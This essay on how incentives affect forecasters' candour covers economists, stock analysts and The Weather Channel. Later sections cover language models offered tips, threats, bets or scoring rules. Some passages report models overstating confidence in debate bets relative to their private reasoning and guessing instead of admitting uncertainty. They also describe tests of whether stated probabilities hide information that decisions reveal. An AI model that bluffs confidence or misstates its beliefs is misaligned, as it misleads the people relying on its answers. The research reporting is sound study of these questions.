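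After their first forecast, everyone saw the Federal Reserve's inflation projections and made a second one. Among people paid a fixed fee, Democrats moved closer to the Fed's number than Republicans did. When the researchers paid for the accuracy of both forecasts, this difference disappeared because Democrats moved less. Rholes and Wabitsch think that Democrats on the fixed fee had partly been exaggerating how much they learned from the Fed. But the researchers also found that people in both parties gave the projections less weight after being paid for the accuracy of their first forecast, probably because they had already thought more carefully about inflation. Democrats paid for accuracy may therefore have moved less both because they had less to learn from the Fed and because they had no reason to exaggerate.

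## Economists, analysts and weather forecasters with reputations to protect

Professional forecasters depend on their reputations, which can bring them clients, promotion and press coverage, and they rarely receive a small payment for each correct answer. A reputation depends on what other people conclude from a forecast, and the forecast that impresses them most may not be the forecaster's best estimate. This is a reason to doubt the argument, made by the economists Michael Keane and David Runkle in 1998, that stock analysts' published forecasts must reflect what the analysts expect because their livelihoods depend on accuracy.

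In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed mathematically that forecasters who want to seem well informed have a reason to stay close to the consensus forecast, while those competing to be the most accurate have a reason to move away from it.

### Seeming well informed

Suppose public information leads everyone to expect 2% economic growth next year, but an economist's own research points to 4%. If the two are equally reliable, her best estimate is 3%, the midpoint.

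Her clients also know the public figure, and next year they will learn the actual growth rate. If they assume she is honest, they can infer from a forecast of 3% that her research pointed to 4%, and they will judge her by how close that research came to the actual rate. She expects growth of 3%, so she expects her research to look one point too high. If she forecasts 2.5% instead, they will infer that her research pointed to 3%, which is the growth she expects. Shading her forecast towards the public figure therefore makes her research look more accurate than it was.

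This works only while her clients take her at her word. Once they expect shading, they will correct for it, which gives her a reason to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that her forecasts can't reveal everything she knows in any stable outcome. In one stable outcome, she says only whether growth will be above or below 2%. That forecast is unbiased but vague, because her clients can't tell how strong her evidence was.

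### Competing to be closest

In the second model, a very large number of forecasters compete, and those who turn out to be right share the credit. All of them give some weight to the public figure, so honest forecasts cluster around 2%. If growth is far from 2%, few forecasters will have predicted it, and each will get more of the credit. The economist who believes growth will be 3% can therefore forecast slightly more than that and face fewer rivals, with almost no loss in her chance of being right. If everyone reasons this way, she will forecast about 3.2%. A prize for first place creates the same incentive in a tournament.

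The next table compares these strategies. It assumes that the public figure and the economist's research each have a typical error of one percentage point, and it averages the squared error over everything her research might show.

| Strategy | Weight on her own research | Her forecast in the example | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest estimate | 50% | 3.0% | 0.50 |
| Competing to be closest | 62% | 3.2% | 0.53 |
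| Shading to seem well informed | 25% | 2.5% | 0.63 |
| Saying only "above" or "below" | not applicable | equivalent to 2.6% | 0.68 |
| Repeating the public figure | 0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |

In this example exaggeration does less damage than shading. Clients who know she is exaggerating can also correct for it, because each forecast still corresponds to one research result.

### Economists who want publicity

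*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) tested whether economists with more to gain from publicity make more unusual forecasts. It used forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that names the firm behind each forecast and holds an annual dinner for the most accurate forecaster. Business Week printed a photograph of the most accurate economist in its own survey. Journalists had little reason to draw attention to the worst forecasters, since a firm that looked foolish might stop taking part. An economist could therefore become famous for an unusual forecast that proved right, with little risk of bad publicity if it proved wrong.

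In the first published version of their paper, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Laster and colleagues analysed 1,197 forecasts of the next year's growth made by 129 firms between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, mostly consultancies, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average. Economists at industrial corporations, who forecast mainly for their employers' own planning, differed by 0.37 points. Banks also stayed fairly close to the consensus, while securities firms strayed further.

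These deviations did not make the forecasts more accurate. Of the 38 firms with the longest records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period. Four beat it in the first ten years and ten in the following nine, but no firm beat it in both periods. Copying the previous month's consensus would have been a good strategy for a firm that wanted only accuracy.

Independent forecasters also had the largest errors, so some may simply have had poorer data or models. The type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus. Laster and colleagues accept that their evidence of strategic behaviour is indirect. They found little sign that economists predicted whatever would suit their own industry, because hardly any group was consistently above or below the consensus.

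As in a tournament, the average of many exaggerated forecasts can still be accurate, because an economist who sees too many rivals forecasting high can stand out by forecasting low. Even Kalshi's traders had no clear advantage over the Bloomberg consensus of professional forecasters. But we can learn little from an accurate average about whether any one economist was candid.

Lamont (2002, *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*) found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. The University of Chicago Magazine reports that their growth forecasts in Business Week moved 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus with every ten years of experience. The large change came among eleven people who founded consulting firms named after themselves. Those who stayed with one employer changed little, so age was probably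 not the cause. Lamont's explanation was that "when you own your own firm, you just want publicity more".

Because Lamont followed the same people over time, lasting differences in talent or temperament can't explain this change. But eleven people are a small sample, and some may have founded firms because they had come to disagree with everyone else, in which case their radical forecasts were sincere.

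### Forecasts without names

If economists exaggerate their forecasts to get their names in the press, they should stop when their forecasts are anonymous. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps its survey of forecasters anonymous partly for this reason. Dean Croushore, an economist who has written about the survey, said that anonymity lets an economist feel "comfortable in forecasting what she really believes will happen".

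Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's test on the anonymous survey and got contradictory results. Stark suggested that a difference in method between the two surveys could explain both sets of results. Anonymity is an obvious candidate, and if it is the reason, Lamont's explanation looks stronger.

But Ottaviani and Sørensen cite the same study as evidence that forecasters face similar incentives in named and anonymous surveys. This could happen if, as Keane and Runkle argued in 1990, professionals give surveys the same forecasts that they sell to clients. An economist who has told her clients to expect 5% growth has little reason to prepare a second, more candid forecast for an anonymous survey. Anonymity would then protect her from embarrassment without changing what she reports.

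The two surveys also have different participants, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of printing names. A better test would randomly assign economists to a named or an anonymous survey and ask them the same questions on the same day. Even this test would work only if the economists were willing to give the survey a different forecast from the one they sell.

### How brokerages reward their analysts

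Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and their employers use this research to win trading and investment banking business. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) studied how forecasts affected analysts' careers, using records of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. Hong and Kubik had no data on pay, so they looked at who moved to or from the ten most prestigious brokerages, where analysts earned far more. In an average year, 2.7% of analysts with at least three years' experience at other brokerages moved up to one of these ten, and 7.8% of those at the top ten moved down.

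Hong and Kubik ranked each analyst's accuracy against that of others covering the same companies and averaged the rankings over three years. They measured optimism by how often an analyst's forecast was above the others' average. The table shows how much more or less likely a move was for analysts at the extremes.

| Record over three years | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
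| Least accurate 10% | 52% lower | 62% higher |
| Most accurate 10% | 41% higher | 32% lower (not statistically significant) |
| Most optimistic 10%, allowing for accuracy | 90% higher | 38% lower |

Keane and Runkle were therefore partly right, since analysts' careers did depend on accuracy. But brokerages also rewarded optimism. The 90% estimate is imprecise and only just significant at the 5% level, so it doesn't prove that optimism helped careers more than accuracy did. The most pessimistic analysts suffered no clear penalty.

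Brokerages had commercial reasons to prefer optimistic analysts, who help to sell shares. They seem to have cared less about accuracy when they had more to sell. Being among the least accurate normally raised an analyst's chance of moving down by about six percentage points. The increase was only about four points if her own brokerage had recently taken public an extra 5% of the companies she covered. The increase was 4.6 points during the share boom of 1996 to 2000, compared with 8.1 points in the preceding decade. Both differences were significant only at the 10% level.

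A secure reputation also weakened the incentive to be accurate. Institutional Investor, a financial magazine, polls fund managers each year and names the best analysts "All-Americans". Being among the least accurate raised other analysts' chance of moving down by 5.2 percentage points, but raised All-Americans' chance by only 1.6 points.

None of this shows that analysts lied, because brokerages may have promoted people who were sincerely optimistic. That would have made published forecasts rosier without anyone misreporting a belief. Press accounts of Merrill Lynch's decision to hire Henry Blodget fit this explanation. The firm had lost Jonathan Cohen, an analyst who relied on valuation models and could not accept the figures that technology companies' managers gave. Blodget was more willing to accept them.

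*Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* provides better evidence of insincerity, because the banks these analysts cover might also hire them. For banks that were possible future employers, analysts made relatively optimistic first forecasts of the year and relatively pessimistic last ones. A low final forecast is easier for a bank to beat when it announces its earnings. The same analysts did not do this for banks that were unlikely to hire them, so general optimism can't explain the pattern. Analysts who favoured possible employers more in their forecasts were also more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

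Neither of Ottaviani and Sørensen's models covers these incentives to flatter, because both assume that forecasters don't care what clients do with a forecast.

### Whether forecasters exaggerate or play safe

Honest economic forecasts should vary less from year to year than the economy does, though people sometimes accuse economists of herding when they do. If growth is usually below 4%, an economist whose research points to 4% should forecast less, perhaps 3%, because her research might be wrong. If growth does reach 4%, she will look timid even though she reported her best estimate.

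A better test is whether the forecast itself helps to predict the error. If economists exaggerate, forecasts above the growth rate that public information suggests will usually be too high. If they shade their forecasts towards that rate, the forecasts above it will usually be too low. Honest forecasts will show neither pattern.

Ottaviani and Sørensen report that most studies find exaggeration, including the most careful studies of analysts' earnings forecasts. Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann found a large effect in forecasts of US Treasury bill rates. According to Laster and colleagues, each 0.10 percentage points a forecaster added to the previous month's consensus raised the forecast error by 0.056 to 0.079 points, so more than half of the typical deviation was a mistake.

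Young analysts are an exception. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for bold forecasts, even after allowing for accuracy. The inexperienced analysts also made fewer bold forecasts. A new analyst may be safest staying close to other analysts' forecasts.

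One possible explanation for the difference between cautious young analysts and bold older economists is that experienced forecasters know how good they are. The model in which forecasters want to seem well informed assumes that they know no more about their own talent than their clients do. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that a forecaster who knows she is talented has a reason to exaggerate, because talented people trust their own research more and so depart further from the public estimate. A less talented forecaster can imitate them. The need for publicity would also explain the economists' boldness.

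Overconfidence could also produce exaggerated forecasts without dishonesty. An economist who thinks her research is better than it is will give it too much weight. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individual forecasters change their predictions too much in response to news, while the average prediction changes too little. The pattern also appears among people who do not call themselves professional forecasters. They presumably have less of a forecasting reputation to protect, which suggests that reputation is not the only cause.

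A biased forecast may be a sincere answer to a different question. Suppose an economist thinks that growth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 4%, and that her employer loses three times as much for each point she overestimates growth as for each point she underestimates it. The most useful number for her employer is 1%, although her average expectation is 2%. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that standard tests have little ability to distinguish such a forecaster from an irrational one.

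Some of the apparent biases may not be reliable. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, found that many patterns in economists' errors would not have helped improve later forecasts. A consistent bias in interest rate forecasts was one of the exceptions. At least among established forecasters, the evidence is stronger for exaggeration than for shading, but it is unclear how much of the exaggeration is deliberate.

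### Too much rain on The Weather Channel

Weather forecasters make daily predictions and soon learn whether they were right, but they might still worry about blame. Someone who gets soaked after hearing that the chance of rain was 5% may be angrier than someone who carries an umbrella for nothing after hearing 20%. A commercial forecaster who wants to keep viewers could therefore have a reason to overstate small chances of rain.

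Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 169,163 forecasts for 42 US locations, collected between November 2004 and January 2006. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of same-day rain 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those days. Same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, but it rained only 18.0% of the time. The gap was larger between April and September, when the figures were 26.2% and 17.6%. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

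This pattern fits a fear of blame, since overstating the risk matters most to viewers when they would otherwise leave the umbrella at home. Bickel and Kim suggested a more mundane cause, the company's software. Meteorologists changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and the software then adjusted the probability and other figures to match. It seemed to treat all probabilities below 30% as nearly equivalent because they all counted as dry, so the published 20% may not have been what any meteorologist believed.

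The forecasts for later days also support a technical explanation. Meteorologists rarely edited forecasts more than six days ahead, but those for eight days ahead were still about five percentage points too high on average. They gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Always forecasting the average frequency of rain would have produced a smaller squared error. Bickel and Kim learned about the process from a meteorologist at the company, who could explain the tools but might have been less ready to discuss commercial motives. Their data can't rule out a commercial motive in the editing or the design of the software.

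Official forecasters do not depend on advertising, and their record is good but not perfect. Bickel and Kim cite a 1977 study in which US National Weather Service forecasts had about 31% less squared error than a constant forecast of the average frequency of rain. The Weather Channel's figure was 36% for same-day forecasts, 32% for one day ahead and 24% for two days ahead. The two studies covered different places and periods, so the comparison is rough.

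*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) compared the official service with two companies, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather, using almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. In early results, the official service did best one day ahead and CustomWeather did best two and three days ahead. The official forecasts for three days ahead were about six percentage points too low on average, so having no advertisers did not prevent bias. A smaller study, *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997), compared about a year of official and media forecasts for Oklahoma City and found no clear winner.

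The Weather Channel's later forecasts may have been better calibrated. Bickel and colleagues found that when the company forecast a 20% chance of rain in six southeastern states, it rained 17% of the time. But this figure combines next-day forecasts with forecasts for more than a week ahead, so it doesn't show that the company had corrected its same-day forecasts.

### When a reputation can reward honesty

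A reputation can encourage honest forecasts only if people can tell good forecasts from bad ones, which is much easier for rain than for economic growth. If the true chance of rain is 5.5% and a forecaster keeps saying 20%, the gap will exceed two standard errors after about 30 forecasts. In an average city, The Weather Channel made that many same-day forecasts of 20% in about four months.

The economist who shades her forecasts to seem well informed is much harder to catch. Under the table's assumptions, it would take 72 annual forecasts, longer than a whole career, for her average squared error to exceed an honest forecaster's by two standard errors. If she exaggerated to compete for attention, it would take nearly 300.

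Frequent forecasts and quick results are not enough to keep forecasters honest. Someone also has to record the forecasts, and people have to use that record when they choose a forecaster. The Weather Channel made frequent forecasts and got quick results, but when it forecast a low chance of rain for the same day, the chance it gave was still far too high. Most viewers don't count how often it rains after a forecast of 20%, and the company's forecasts were not archived, so Bickel and Kim had to save them every day.

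Ottaviani and Sørensen show that an economist does best by forecasting honestly if her clients commit in advance to judging her only by the size of her error. She has an incentive to shade her forecast because clients try to infer how good her research was, so they can get better forecasts by ignoring that question and sticking to a simple rule. For probabilities, the rule should be a proper score such as the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 20% when the chance is 5.5% has an expected Brier score of 0.073, compared with 0.052 for an honest one.

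Business magazines that praise only the winner do not follow a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Brokerages come closer, because each analyst forecasts the earnings of about nine companies and the results arrive within a year or so. Accuracy did affect analysts' careers, but their employers also wanted to sell shares. Even a perfect scoring system would not make analysts candid if they could earn more by pleasing their employers.

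Clients of economists could shorten the wait by asking for more forecasts. An economist who predicted inflation every month would make 72 forecasts in six years. But one unexpected event, such as a jump in oil prices, can spoil many monthly forecasts at once, in which case they provide less evidence than 72 independent forecasts would.

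## Language models told in the prompt that something is at stake

An economist who publishes a bad forecast may lose clients, but a language model has no way to receive a $1,000 tip offered in its prompt (the text a user gives it). The offer could still change the model's answer, because these models are trained on text written by people, who often describe working harder when money depends on the result.

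A stake described in a prompt can only work the way an instruction does, through the model's response to the words. It doesn't change the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. A reward in training does, so its effect carries over to later conversations even if nobody mentions a reward.

### Tips and threats

Some users believe that models give better answers when bribed or threatened, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said something similar about threats. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and two Gemini Flash models 198 multiple-choice problems in doctoral-level science and 100 in engineering.

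The researchers asked each question 25 times with each of nine prompts. One prompt added nothing to the question. In others, they offered a tip of $1,000 or $1 trillion, or threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. In the most elaborate, they told the model it was an expert who needed money for their mother's cancer treatment and would earn $1 billion for doing well.

No tip or threat reliably improved the answers. Testing eight altered prompts on five models and two sets of questions gave 80 comparisons with the plain prompt. Fifteen showed a significant difference, compared with about four expected by chance, so the wording had some effect. But 14 of the 15 involved the two Gemini models, and some of the differences were for the worse. One shutdown threat was written as an email, and the Gemini models sometimes discussed the email instead of answering the question.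 The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's engineering score by nearly 10 percentage points but did not raise the other models' scores by a similar amount.

Results on single questions varied much more. Altering the prompt could raise a model's success rate on one question by up to 36 percentage points or lower it by up to 35, and Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions it would help with. Some of these swings may be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts with the same prompt will differ by at least 28 points about once in 15 comparisons. A user who adds a threat and sees a better answer to one question could easily conclude that threats work.

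Promises of money also made little difference to the accuracy of newer models. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus. The models got 68.6% right when promised $0.50 per correct answer, 68.1% when told they would earn nothing, and 68.5% when the prompt didn't mention pay.

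Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can write more or less of it. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that each question sets off a fixed computation and that a model has no effort to adjust. Their experiment left little room for the amount of reasoning to vary, since it counted any response over 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), including the reasoning, as wrong. The models also averaged at least 90% on four of the eight tasks without any incentive, so they could hardly improve on those.

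### Asking for effort and offering a reward for it

Cash may be the wrong thing to offer a model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, instead offered each model outcomes it had consistently chosen over others. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. A ranking fitted to these choices predicted 94% of further choices.

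The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. In the main test, the prompt said that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the prompts.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first (ties excluded) |
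|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to try hard, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The models did better work when they received a direct plea, but not when they were promised an outcome they ranked highly. The judges may have partly rewarded length, since the plea made the reports on technical failures about 66 words longer. But it also made translations more fluent, so length can't be the whole explanation. The result for harmful causes, which excludes outright refusals, shows that the models did not ignore the consequences altogether. Writing an essay is different from forecasting, but someone who wants a carefully researched forecast would probably do better to ask for one than to promise a reward.

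Promising a model money can change its reported motivation more than its performance. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked older models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation for a task from 0 to 100. A promise of $1,000 raised the ratings and made the models more likely to pick that task over another. Prompts meant to motivate the models had mixed effects on their performance, but telling them that the task was meaningless reliably made their work worse.

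*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that the incentives companies write into a model's instructions appeared to have no effect unless the payoffs in the task itself also changed. An example of such an incentive is telling the model that users' satisfaction is its main measure of success.

### Prompts that change how sure a model sounds

A described reward may still affect candour by changing how much doubt a model expresses. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B answered maths problems under two prompts, one that praised hedging when uncertain and one that praised confident, concise answers. The model hedged in three or four of every 24 answers under the first prompt and in one of 24 under the second. When it reasoned at length, it got 19 of 24 right under the first prompt and 16 under the second. These samples are tiny, but they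 suggest that praising confidence may make a model sound more confident without making it more accurate.

Bets can also encourage bluffing when other people or models see them. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) compared the confidence that debating models expressed with the figures in their private reasoning. When the bets were public, the two differed in 20.4% of the cases where the reasoning contained a figure, and in 15.7% the model bet more than its reasoning justified. In some cases the model explicitly described its bet as strategic in its reasoning. But the two also differed in 17.6% of cases in ordinary debates between copies of the same model, so making the bets public may have added little.

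### Betting with fictional coins

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked three models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) to forecast whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. The forecasters saw 25 questions at a time and learned the results of each round before starting the next.

In the control runs, the forecasters answered only yes or no. In the betting runs, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 fictional coins on each forecast, from a starting balance of a million. A correct forecast won the amount staked and a wrong one lost it. Each forecaster did three runs of each kind, for nine runs and 5,400 forecasts per condition.

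The forecasts were right 81.5% of the time with coins and 79.1% without (p = 0.089). With so few runs, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about five percentage points. The betting forecasters improved faster, from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the fourth, while the others went from 79.4% to 82.3%. But the coins were at stake from the start, so if they had made the models more careful, the betting forecasters should have been more accurate than the others in the first round, but they were less accurate.

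Forecasters could also learn a simple pattern. Four of the six answering models got at least 90% of the questions right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. A forecaster who always predicted success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, more often than either group of forecasters. The betting forecasters came closer to following this rule, predicting success for the weak models about 31% of the time, compared with 48% in the control runs.

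Todasco suggests that a falling balance made mistakes more noticeable to the models. But one prompt addressed a careful forecaster and the other an expert gambler, so the coins may not have caused the faster improvement.

The clearest result was that larger bets were more often right.

| Coins staked | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
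| 10,001 to just under 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The size of a bet therefore gave some indication of the model's confidence, but this doesn't mean that betting made the models more honest. The control forecasters had no way to express confidence, because they would answer "yes" whether they put the chance at 55% or 95%. Todasco never asked them for a probability, which might have separated the safe forecasts from the doubtful ones just as well. The forecasters also had no obvious reason to hide what they thought about another model's arithmetic.

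Timing may explain part of the pattern. The average balance grew from 1 million coins at the start to 4.3 million before the last round, so the models could place larger bets as their forecasts became more accurate. Timing can't explain all of it, because even in the last round only 87% of forecasts were right.

The bets are also hard to convert into probabilities. At even odds, the expected gain on a forecast is proportional to the stake, so a forecaster that wanted only the highest expected balance would put one coin on each question, then raise the bets on its safest forecasts to the maximum until the coins ran out. The models mostly spread their bets more evenly, perhaps out of something like caution or because they were imitating human gamblers. In one run, Qwen staked a single coin on every question in the first round, so those bets didn't show which forecasts it considered safe. An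 organiser who wants probabilities would do better to ask for them and use a proper score, as Todasco recommends for future experiments.

### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

A model's decisions may reveal information that its stated probability leaves out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then tried to predict which patients had the condition, first from the stated probability alone and then from both the probability and the decision.

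Suppose a model assigns each of a hundred patients a 30% probability of having a condition but diagnoses it in only twenty of them, and those twenty have it far more often than the other eighty. The model must have responded to something about these patients that the stated probability left out. If that probability had included everything relevant to the decision, knowing the decision would not improve the prediction. The researchers can run this test without knowing how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

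The researchers used four medical conditions, with 200 cases for each. They also asked for a probability again after telling the models that they would be scored by squared error.

| Model | Reduction in prediction error from knowing the decision (95% range) | Usual variation when asked again, in percentage points | Typical change after mentioning the score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
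| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 9.7 | 21.8 |

In a second statistical test, the decisions contained extra information for every model and condition, though only a little for the stronger models. Most models were also more likely to diagnose a condition when they had given it a higher probability, as expected if the stated probabilities were meaningful. Llama's decisions about fever were the one clear exception.

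The extra information doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. When the researchers repeated a question, the stated probability typically varied by about 10 points. A decision from a separate conversation is in effect another noisy reading of the same judgement, and two noisy readings usually predict better than one, even if the model was sincere both times.

A dishonest model could also pass the test. Suppose it states 60% whenever its decisions reflect a belief of 70%, and misstates every other probability by a similar rule. Anyone who knew the rule could recover the model's beliefs from its stated probabilities, so its decisions would add no information. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate deception.

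Mentioning the squared-error score in the prompt changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers about as much as asking again did. Only Llama's answers changed much more. In the urn experiment, by contrast, showing people how the payment worked nearly doubled their false reports.

But a model that responded to the score could give the same answers as one that ignored it, because squared error gives a model that already reports its belief no reason to change. Telling the model that it will be marked by the linear score, which rewards claims of certainty, would be more informative. A model that responded to the score would then move to 0% or 100%, while one that ignored the score or put honesty first would not change its answers.

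### Penalties for wrong answers

A stake should sometimes change a decision without changing the belief behind it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earned one point, declining to answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer carried a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. If it is 89% sure, it can expect to lose about 0.2 points by answering.

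The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, as honesty requires, since a penalty doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. But the models also kept answering almost every question, even on a very hard exam where they made many mistakes. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference. When the researchers used each model's stated confidence to make that decision for it, GPT-5-mini's average loss on the hard exam under large penalties fell by more than 80%, which shows that its stated confidence was useful even though it had failed to act on it.

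Newer models that reason before answering can handle such trade-offs, at least in simple cases. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models tables of past cases from which they could calculate the correct probability. A separate prompt stated the penalties for a false alarm and a missed case and asked for a decision. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the best decision for every combination of penalties in the simplest problems. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 made the best decision only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the researchers supplied the probability.

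The earlier failures may therefore be partly due to the models and settings that Wang and colleagues used. The tasks also differed, since counting cases in a table is easier than judging whether one knows the answer to an obscure question. Sun and colleagues can't tell whether a score affects honesty, because whenever they asked for a probability, they described a proper score and told the model that its true belief would earn the most.

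### Trading real money

Models can also trade with their operators' real money. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model could search the web, consult its notes and place trades without human approval. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2 lost 20.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 25.9%.

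These losses are weak evidence of whether the models traded on sincere estimates. To make money, a model has to be more accurate than the market price by enough to cover fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. The losses also depended heavily on the exchange. In one month, the same six models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but 1.1% on Polymarket, where they could choose from all the available markets. One of the six made no trades on Polymarket.

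The experiment can't show whether real money made the models trade more carefully. Four newer models traded with simulated money, but only for the last three days. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% from five trades and Gemini 3.1 Pro made none. Simulated orders always went through, whereas the exchanges often rejected real orders because nobody would take the other side. The real-money and simulated-money groups also differed in their models, dates and trading conditions, and Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.

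A much larger set of trading records has the same limitation. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts that users funded with real cryptocurrency. A single model, Qwen3-235B, traded on these accounts for 21 days. The paper also covers a later group of agents that traded in a different market, mostly with simulated money. Neither group showed any ability to predict the direction of prices, and the later group lost money.

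To isolate the effect of money, researchers would have to run the same model at the same time in two accounts, one with real money and one without, using the same markets and the same rules for filling orders. They would also have to vary separately whether the money was real and what the prompt said about it. A customer of a betting exchange knows that they can lose their own money, whereas a model receives its balance as a number in the prompt, and the person who funded the account bears any loss. If the two accounts looked identical to the model, it could not respond to whether the money was real.

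## Language models trained with proper scoring rules

A reward in training changes a model's weights, unlike a reward promised in a prompt, so the formula behind it matters. When developers train models to reason about maths, code or facts, they commonly give one point for a correct answer and none for any other response.

### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" when only correct answers earn points. Kalai and colleagues prove that admitting ignorance is never the best response under this kind of marking, whatever a model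 believes about the question.

Adding a confidence figure to the answer doesn't help either, because it doesn't affect the reward. A correct answer earns the same point whether the model's stated confidence is 51% or 100%.

The benchmarks that developers use to compare models have the same flaw. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A developer who trains a model to admit doubt may therefore see it fall in the rankings.

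Models often start out with better probabilities than they end up with. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text, and developers score those probabilities with the log score, which is strictly proper. OpenAI found that the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. After reinforcement learning, it was much less so. (These were the model's internal probabilities for each option and not figures it wrote in its answers.)

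Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 90% sure, and deducting nine points for a wrong answer. For a confidence threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. Models that were only told about penalties like these mostly kept answering, so training probably has to apply the penalty too.

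### Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence

A 90% threshold shows only whether a model is more or less than 90% sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to give a confidence *q* with each answer. An answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the reward is that score minus the squared difference between the score and *q*. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*².

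If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals the real chance and negative otherwise, so the best confidence to state is *p*. The expected reward is then *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In theory, therefore, the penalty for misplaced confidence does not reduce accuracy.

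The next table gives the expected reward under three formulas, assuming the model always states the right confidence.

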